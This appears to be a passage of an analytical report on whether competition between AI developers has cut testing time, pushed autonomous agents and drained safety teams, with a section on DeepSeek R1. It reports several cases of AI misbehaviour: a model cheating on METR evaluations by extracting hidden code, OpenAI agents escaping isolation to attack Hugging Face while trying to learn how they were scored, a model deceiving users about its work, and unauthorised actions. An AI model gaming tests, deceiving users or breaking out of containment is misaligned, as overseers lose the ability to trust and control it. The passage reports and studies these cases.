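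For some later models, developers report how many hours testers worked instead of how long they had access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that one contractor spent roughly 100 hours trying to break the model's safeguards and another spent about 16. One person would take two and a half weeks to work 100 hours, while a team of six would take about two days, so readers can infer little from the total about whether the release date limited the testing.

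### Can automated tests make up for lost time?

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The amount of automated testing has grown. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the company used about 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time for automated red teaming, meaning deliberate attacks on a model to expose its faults, before the model's general release in July 2026. On 10,000 chips, that work would take 70 hours, or about three days, and no team of people could try as many attacks in that time.

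There is also evidence that safeguards have improved. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the later model's safeguards as the earlier model's. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

But after testers find a fault, the developer has to fix it and someone has to check the repair. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its own tests confirmed the repair. AISI was unable to check the final version properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Lack of time may not have been the reason, but the public had to rely on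 OpenAI's claim that the repair worked.

Evaluators also need time to work out what to test. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before its launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken significant time to develop. More computing power would not have solved that problem unless AI could have designed the experiments.

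Test results can also be hard to interpret. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

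METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported the model's misbehaviour, but warned that future models might merely become better at hiding it. To tell whether that had happened, evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems, which three more weeks of ordinary testing before release would not provide. OpenAI's reply therefore holds for searches that a computer can repeat and score reliably, but much less for designing tests, checking fixes and understanding results.

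### Releases that developers and governments slowed down

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies and planned to release similar models to the public later, according to Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026). The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, so Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important software first. Anthropic's safety framework did not require the restriction, according to hugobowne's summary of the model's system card. The company had also, for the first time, held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting its own staff use it widely.

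A developer that always put speed first would have sold the model to everyone, but sceptics saw a commercial motive in the restriction. Altman called this kind of safety warning "fear-based marketing", and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared it to OpenAI's publicity for GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI also stressed the dangers of a model it was holding back. If scarcity attracts customers, a restricted release may cost a developer less revenue than it seems to.

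The decision also fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can be more careful when its lead is bigger. Mythos Preview was a larger jump in capability than most earlier releases. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which AISI's tests suggested was nearly as good at cyberattacks. OpenAI made a version available to the general public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests. One explanation for the opposite decisions is that the companies have different attitudes to risk. Another is that Anthropic was ahead and OpenAI was catching up, so delay would not have harmed them equally.

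In June the United States government imposed delays of its own. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with Commerce Department export controls. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) quotes. The suspension lasted 19 days, close to the longest time by which Gemini 3 could have shifted the release of GPT-5.2. At the government's request, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

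OpenAI kept testing its safeguards during the preview, and later described its evaluation over the whole period before general release as its most extensive yet. This suggests a developer may use extra time for safety work when someone else sets the release date. It isn't proof, because OpenAI had already said at the start of the preview, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, that it had tested its safeguards more than for any earlier release. The government that caused the delays wants to stay ahead of China, so a state in a race can still slow its own companies.

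Accidents can also slow developers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused a large training run. It also required its new model to pass tests before staff could use it, and then restricted internal use for a period. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these checks as part of a stricter set of controls. Competition had not eased that summer (Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in the same month), but the break-in had given OpenAI a new reason to worry about its own models.

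### One choice or two?

A developer that finishes a model on 1 November and plans to release it on 1 December has 30 days for testing. If a rival's announcement leads it to move the release up to 16 November, it has 15. The earlier release shortens testing even if no one at the company decides that safety matters less.

A developer can compensate for a shorter testing period by running more tests at once, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o and GPT-5.6, or by starting tests before the model is finished. Outside red-teamers had access to early versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before launch, although the evaluations under OpenAI's safety framework took one week. Further training can change a model after the tests, and a former OpenAI employee criticised early testing for that reason. The company said the versions it tested were nearly identical to the ones it released.

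A developer can also make one of these choices without the other. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Outside testing was thin, and only selected American organisations could use the model. Access to Mythos 5 had been similarly restricted, yet AISI had tested it and had reported 17 unauthorised actions by it only weeks earlier. Anthropic has not publicly explained the difference, and nothing suggests that it was short of time. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* points out that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, a direct competitor, in the same period.

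The earlier toy example gives a sense of how much the overlap between testing and release dates weakens the evidence for a common cause. With the 80% and 20% figures, all four choices occur together 3.3 times as often as they would if they were independent. If thin testing always followed from an early release, there would be only three separate choices. All three would occur together with a probability of

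0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26,

compared with 0.125 if they were independent, or 2.1 times as often. A hurried launch with hurried tests counts as somewhere between one and two pieces of evidence about rivalry, depending on how much the developer could have done to protect the tests.

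## Has rivalry pushed developers toward autonomous agents?

A company can move a launch date within days of a competitor's announcement, but building an autonomous agent takes longer. So if rivalry pushes developers toward agents, it probably does so by changing how much they expect to earn if they build an agent and lose if they don't. By autumn 2026, several of the largest developers were selling competing agents, but that alone doesn't show that competition led them to build them.

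### What an agent is worth

An agent can do part of an assistant's job, such as answering a colleague's email without help (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*), so its developer can charge for that labour.

OpenAI initially offered its Dots agents to individuals only with subscriptions of at least $100 a month. Meta's agent, Muse, is free for most uses, but Meta plans to take a cut of the transactions Muse makes, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to earn more per user than the company's apps do.

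Agents also give developers access to people's accounts. Muse and Dots can both reach a user's emails, logins and calendar, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026). Someone who has connected a bank account to one agent and spent months teaching it their preferences has a reason not to switch. If most people keep the first agent they adopt, a developer that arrives three months late loses much more than three months of sales. Delay would then hurt a developer more with agents than with chatbots, which people can switch between quickly.

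### The cost of asking permission

An agent that stops to ask for approval is slower. If a task has 40 steps that take the agent a minute each, and its user takes ten minutes on average to notice and answer a request, asking before every step lengthens the task from 40 minutes to 440.

| Approvals required | Time with today's agent | Time if the agent works ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 7 hours 20 minutes | 6 hours 44 minutes |
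| Two sensitive steps | 60 minutes | 24 minutes |
| None | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |

Almost all the time saved comes from dropping the 38 routine approvals, which any developer would want to do even without rivals. Dropping the last two is more worrying, because they cover actions such as payments. Doing so makes today's agent 1.5 times as fast, but the faster agent six times as fast. The temptation to drop them therefore grows as models improve, even if competition stays the same. Rivalry adds to it because impatient customers can switch to an agent that asks less often.

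So far, the two largest developers of consumer agents have kept user approval for some actions. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says that Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and that users choose whether it can send mail or only read it. A second program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. According to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, OpenAI designed Dots to ask before changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software, and lets users add their own rules. These actions are only examples, so they don't show which agent asks more often.

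The Sentinel fits the cost-of-delay argument because it replaces some human approvals, which take the user's time, with an automatic check that mainly takes computing power. Whether this is as safe depends on how often the Sentinel misses something a person would have caught.

### The launches of 2026

The open-source agent OpenClaw was already popular when the large companies launched their own agents. *Elon Musk admite que o Grok Bot custa caro demais para operar*, a commentary published by Ghedin (2026), calls Grok Bot, the assistant from Musk's company SpaceX, an answer to OpenClaw. According to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), Platformer similarly described Meta's Muse as a more consumer-friendly version of OpenClaw.

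| Date in 2026 | Launch | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| August | SpaceX's Grok Bot | By November it had 800,000 paid weekly users |
| 8 September | Meta's Muse | Adults in the United States |
| 29 September | OpenAI's Dots | Subscribers to expensive and business plans, outside most of Europe |
| 21 October | Anthropic's Claude Duet | Research preview |
| 2 December | Wider release of Dots | Subscribers paying $20 a month, including in Europe |

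*Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the figure for Grok Bot, and *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) gives the date for Claude Duet. More than 500,000 people used Muse in its first week. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October, though not everyone with an account is a weekly user. For comparison, Meta's Threads app had reached 100 million users in five days.

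There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI was reacting to its rivals. Before Dots came out, The Information reported in *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse* that OpenAI was working on features to match Grok Bot and considering how to answer Muse. Dots came out 21 days after Muse, and Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, called it an answer to Muse. In November, Forlini (2026) wrote in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* that Muse's success had convinced the industry that personal agents were the next step.

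It is much less clear that Muse caused OpenAI to build an agent. The Information credits OpenAI with pioneering AI that can take over a web browser, so the company was working on agents well before Muse. OpenAI launched Dots at its annual developer conference, along with more than 20 other products. One source at the company told Forlini that staff had worked long hours in the preceding weeks, but also that OpenAI had held back most major launches for two weeks to save them for the event. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026) reports that voice commands failed in the live demonstration. That could be a sign of haste, but demonstrations also fail for other reasons.

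The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots ran on the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned. Competition with Muse may have influenced when and how OpenAI sold its agent, but it did not make the company use its newest model regardless of its flaws.

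Computing costs also slowed the contest. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, and OpenAI waited two months before offering the agents to subscribers on cheaper plans. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company credited more efficient models for that expansion in December. GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

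### Agents that build the next model

Agents also speed up the developers' own research. In a survey that Anthropic published in December 2025, its engineers and researchers estimated that they used its model Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive. People often misjudge their own productivity, and the survey is a year old. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI was aiming for an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

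Using agents for AI research could intensify a race more than any consumer product. Suppose two developers start level, but one's research goes 1.5 times as fast as the other's. After a year, the faster developer has made 18 months of progress and its rival 12, so it leads by six months. After two years, it leads by a year. A developer that releases a consumer agent late loses some customers, whereas one with slower research falls further behind every month. The effect is probably smaller than in this example, since researchers also have to wait for training runs and computing power.

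Anyone can download Muse, but a developer can only guess how much of a competitor's research is now done by agents. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, that kind of hidden progress makes mutual restraint fragile.

Altman gave the public's interest in knowing about the research targets as his reason for announcing them, and did not present them as a response to a competitor. A developer with no rivals would also want faster research. But having people check each result would slow any developer down, and one in a race would also fall behind its competitors.

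### The break-in at Hugging Face

Developers publish little that would let outsiders judge whether agents are safe. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 deployed agents published in February 2026, found that most of their developers shared little information about safety and evaluations. The survey predates that autumn's launches. Meta's announcement of Muse describes its safeguards at length but gives no results from testing them.

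Fear of lawsuits or embarrassment seems at least as likely as rivalry to explain why companies withhold test results. Publishing the results of tests a company has already run takes little time, so the pressure to avoid delay gives it no strong reason to hold them back.

In the best-known failure, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July. METR's independent investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, so the public may not know how common such incidents are.

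The main official statements blame OpenAI's safeguards and do not mention competitors:

- Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into what the office called a complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards, in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).
- A coalition of states accused OpenAI of failing to test and deploy its technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Pennsylvania attorney general added that innovation must not come at the expense of public safety, which is about as close as any of them came to blaming haste.
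- California sued OpenAI on 16 November. As the Los Angeles Times reported, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

METR studied why the agents acted as they did, not why OpenAI failed to contain them. The states have little reason to discuss competition either, because a company can be liable for poor safeguards whatever its motive. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence that rivalry played no part. Internal records would be far more informative, for example if they showed that managers rejected stronger isolation because it would slow the work. The lawsuit may uncover such records.

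The break-in is also an awkward example of too little testing, because it happened while OpenAI was testing what its agents could do. The harm occurred because OpenAI failed to contain them.

*Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Arámburo and Khanna, 2026) mentions incidents at Anthropic and Meta similar to OpenAI's, and refers to the companies' race only as background. Competitive pressure on all three companies could have caused these failures. The technology could also have caused them, because all three were training capable agents that nobody fully knew how to control.

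### Would a company without rivals build agents?

OpenClaw suggests that people wanted agents before the largest companies were selling them. Models had also become good enough to do the work, and a monopolist would probably have noticed both the demand and the improvement in models.

The strongest sign of rivalry is that companies are selling agents at prices that may not cover their costs. In early November Musk called the cost of running Grok Bot "unsustainably high relative to revenue". Meta hopes to make Muse use computing power ten times as efficiently within a year, and to make it highly profitable within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a report on the company's October results. A company with no competitors could wait for costs to fall. But firms also accept early losses on products they believe in. Meta has lost more than $85 billion since 2021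 on Reality Labs, its virtual-reality headset division, while leading that market for most of the period.

Rivalry might lead a company to build an agent it would otherwise reject, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company earns 100 a year from its chatbot. Replacing the chatbot with an agent would raise revenue to 130 but add 50 in running costs, leaving 80. A monopolist would keep the chatbot. But suppose a rival will launch an agent and take 60% of the customers of any company without one. Keeping the chatbot would then earn only 40, so the company builds the agent.

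The monopolist would also build the agent once the extra cost fell below 30. That would take less than three months if costs fell tenfold in a year, as Meta hopes, or almost nine months if they only halved each year. Rivalry would lead developers to build the agent that much sooner, leaving them less time to learn how to control it.

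## Has product pressure drained AI safety teams?

Learning how to control more capable models is mainly the job of a developer's safety researchers, who compete with product teams for staff, chips and their leaders' attention. If rivalry makes every launch more urgent, the safety researchers should get less of all three. Since 2024 OpenAI has closed three teams that worked on the risks or social effects of very powerful AI, and researchers leaving both OpenAI and Anthropic have issued public warnings. After the first closure, an article in Lawfare concluded that OpenAI seemed no longer to take catastrophic risk seriously. But few of the people who left blamed competitors, and OpenAI moved most of the closed teams' remaining staff to other teams.

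### The 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. That share was potentially worth more than $1 billion.

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got close to 20%. About six people who knew the team's work said it received a much smaller share in the ordinary quarterly budget, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. In 2026, four people who had worked on or closely with the team told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker that it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. In their report, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI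 #16*, one researcher added that most of this was on the oldest and worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

The promise was vague, so an allocation of 1–2% might not have broken it at first. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. But when Leike complained, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. She probably would not have said that if she had expected the team to get most of its chips in the fourth year.

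The two percentages may also have different bases. The promise referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the 1–2% seems to be a share of everything the company had. If its total had doubled, 2% of the new total would be 4% of the old one, which is still below even the 5% reading.

Leike told The New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Competition for researchers may therefore have encouraged OpenAI to make a generous promise about safety. That competition put less pressure on the company to keep the promise, perhaps because outsiders couldn't see how many chips the team had.

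### Why Sutskever and Leike left

Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. Leike announced his resignation on 17 May, four days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which had undergone a single week of framework tests. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them.

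Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They said the company would emphasise testing models under development much more than theoretical work about future ones. This may have been a sincere scientific judgment, but it also favoured safety work that helps a company launch its next product.

Company politics explains part of what happened. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting chips worsened after that, and sources also said the team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

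Sutskever objected to what he saw as Altman's dishonesty more than to any particular product. He had collected about 70 pages of internal messages for the board, and concluded that Altman's conduct did not create the right environment for building safe AI.

A power struggle can explain why the safety team lost an argument over chips, but not why chips were scarce enough to argue over. Rivalry could have contributed to the scarcity. Superalignment's research didn't hold up any launch, so by the cost-of-delay calculation, a racing developer would have little reason to cut it unless more chips couldn't be bought quickly. A job that takes eight months on all of a developer's chips takes ten months on 80% of them, so giving a fifth of the chips to safety would delay the job by two months. In an intense race, that delay could matter far more than the price of those chips.

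Leike's account fits this explanation, but he blamed products, not rivals, and none of Kahn's witnesses linked the refusals to a particular competitor.

### The later closures

In October 2024, as Miles Brundage was leaving OpenAI, the company closed the AGI Readiness team he led. The team advised OpenAI on how prepared the world was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as a person. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage cited growing limits on what he could publish. Quartz reported that the team's economists went to work for OpenAI's new chief economist and that the company would reassign the others. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion that month, according to NBC DFW, so it could have afforded to keep a small policy team.

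The third closure was less significant than the team's name suggests. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven members elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". "Alignment" usually means making AI systems do what people intend, but this team's job was to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, presents the closure as part of a wider effort to spread safety and mission work across research and product teams.

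In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice president. Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the company's faster testing the year before, left in the reorganisation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The merger could give safety researchers more influence over how the company trains its models. But it also gives them a boss who is responsible for making those models more capable, and who may find it easier to overrule them quietly. Even so, OpenAI paused a large training run after the break-in at Hugging Face.

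Reorganisations like these make it hard to tell whether a company is doing less safety work. Published figures on safety resources don't help much, and nearly all of them come from OpenAI. The 25 people on Superalignment in 2024 and the seven on Mission Alignment in 2026 had different jobs, so the two numbers don't show a trend. OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-5.6 used about as much computing power as 80 chips running for a year. That is a small amount for a frontier developer, but it covers only one kind of safety work on one model.

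### What the people who left said

The table lists six people's reasons for resigning. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) covers the two who left in February 2026, and Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) covers Jacob Coxon.

| Date | Who left | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly |
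| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Safety came second to products, and the team lacked computing power |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, OpenAI | Growing limits on what he could publish |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Nothing specific, but wrote of how hard it was to let values govern actions |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Plans for advertising, and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate users |
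| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Companies were racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives |

Leike and Hitzig objected to commercial priorities, while Kokotajlo objected to the people in charge. Someone can distrust a company's leaders without thinking that competition has corrupted them. Only Coxon objected mainly to the race itself.

Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, but did not work on a safety team. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because no rival would be as careful. He told Axios, for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it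 to come under pressure to cut corners. His testimony is therefore good evidence that the race feels intense inside Anthropic, but not that it has already weakened the company's safety work.

He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which people could use to justify pressing on. An exaggerated fear of losing can drive a developer as hard as a justified one. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so his warning is hard to dismiss as marketing, though his forecast could still be wrong. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that within days, the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for slower development.

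There is less evidence about the other developers. Axios mentions earlier resignations over safety by longtime Google employees. Two xAI co-founders quit within 24 hours of each other in February 2026, but their departures alone don't show that safety was a reason. Meta employees were among more than 1,300 people at frontier developers who signed a letter in July 2026 asking for ways to slow automated AI development. The letter shows concern among people who stayed, but it doesn't show that Meta had cut its safety staff.

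### Two disputed dismissals

OpenAI has also fired safety staff, and in both 2026 cases the two sides give incompatible reasons. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed a senior safety executive after she opposed plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

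In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

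Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. If rivalry contributed to the case, it probably did so by encouraging secrecy. A company that fears its competitors has more reason to guard information, including what outside evaluators and safety researchers at other companies need. The three researchers also warned that the firings had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If so, employees may complain publicly about fewer future problems.

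### What departures can and can't show

The number of safety researchers who leave a company is a poor measure of how it treats safety, partly because the number grows with the size of the team. Suppose 15% leave every year for ordinary reasons, such as better pay or a wish to live somewhere else. A developer with 40 safety researchers loses six a year. If it expands to 200, it loses 30, some of whom will probably criticise it as they leave. The developer would then look worse in the news despite employing five times as many safety researchers.

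Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. But the threat alone could have kept people quiet, so the lack of earlier complaints is weak evidence that earlier staff were content.

People who stay may be as worried as those who leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. His statement is at least as good as Coxon's as evidence about rivalry, because he works on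 safety and had no resignation to justify. But it is about why companies build powerful AI at all, and doesn't show how many chips or people their safety teams receive.

Safety researchers who leave one developer often go to another. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that several former OpenAI employees had moved to Anthropic by July 2026. When safety researchers make that move, the industry as a whole keeps them, although OpenAI's own models may get less scrutiny. Such moves also suggest that the race isn't the only cause of the departures, since the two companies compete at the same frontier and one still attracts people who are leaving the other.

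The most consequential departure of this kind came in 2020, when Dario Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and went on to found Anthropic. Earlier, while OpenAI was negotiating a deal with Microsoft, Amodei had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was to protect a clause in OpenAI's charter under which it might one day stop competing with other developers and work with them instead. Altman agreed, but Amodei then found that the deal allowed Microsoft to block any merger. He later said this had betrayed 80% of the charter.

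## What did DeepSeek R1 change?

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model abruptly changed many Americans' minds about how far ahead their country was in AI. DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou, China, owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. If race intensity is a strong common cause, all four choices should have become riskier over the following months. Some of what happened fits this prediction, but companies and governments had planned several of the best-known events before R1 came out.

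### A model that anyone could download

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had released the first such models four months earlier. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company started with V3, a language model from December 2024, and gave it maths and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model tried each problem 16 times, and the training method scored each attempt against the average of the 16. If four attempts were correct, each of those scored 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then made the steps in the better attempts more likely.

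Trial-and-error training alone, without any examples of human reasoning, raised the model's score on a 2024 American maths competition, the AIME, from 16% to 78%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, gave answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3 and trained it first on edited examples of R1-Zero's reasoning, then by the same trial-and-error method. The table compares R1 with OpenAI's o1, using scores for o1 that DeepSeek took from official reports.

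| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

That version of o1 was only five weeks old when R1 came out on 20 January.

DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could run it, change it or build products with it. By September, people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. American developers who charged for their models now had to compete with a free one that did some of the same work, and DeepSeek could not withdraw R1.

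Free copies of R1 also make it less useful for another developer to withhold a similar model, because some of the harm would happen anyway. DeepSeek rates R1's safety on its own as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and higher when a separate risk-control system checks its answers. But someone running a downloaded copy can leave that system out, and DeepSeek acknowledges that further training can weaken the model's built-in protections.

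### What it cost

DeepSeek's estimate that training V3 cost $5.58 million caused alarm in January 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the figure misleading because it left out research, experiments and data. DeepSeek first published the cost of turning V3 into R1 in September. It was $294,000, for 147,000 hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The two figures total about $5.9 million.

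DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, valued at about $1 billion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. That is around 170 times the roughly $6 million cost of the two training stages. A company needs the extra chips for experiments, failed attempts and models it has not yet released, so nobody could have started from nothing and built R1 for $6 million.

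Amodei also argued that V3's low cost was roughly what people in the industry should have expected. Training a model of a given quality was getting about four times cheaper each year, and he judged V3 to be somewhat worse than the best American models, by a factor of two. A model of V3's quality should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, a smaller saving than the trend predicts. Amodei runs a competitor and had reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but he took DeepSeek's figures at face value.

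### The fall in Nvidia's shares

Investors hardly reacted when R1 came out. Over the following weekend DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store, and on Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Channels TV's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (2025) puts the loss in market value at $589 billion, and NBC DFW reported that it was the biggest one-day loss for any American company. Shares in Broadcom, another chip company, fell more than 19%, according to Fortune (2025).

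The timing suggests that perception changed more than capability. R1 had been public for a week, and V3, which Amodei considered the real innovation, had been public for a month.

The fall is also a poor measure of race intensity. Investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. If they had expected American companies to race harder, they should have expected those companies to buy more chips. Amodei made a similar point when he called the fall "baffling". He argued that when training gets cheaper, developers tend to spend the savings on training better models.

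Altman's response is more direct evidence, because he publicly connected a rival's model with releasing OpenAI's own models sooner. In a post quoted in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025), he called R1 impressive, said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor", and added "we will pull up some releases". Trump called R1 a "wakeup call" for American industry but also a "positive development", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025).

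### What was already under way

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, so the US government changed and perceived rivalry rose in the same week. The table separates the effects of these two changes as far as the dates allow.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Could R1 have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI | No. The Republican platform had promised this in July 2024 |
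| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project | No. A project of this size takes months to arrange |
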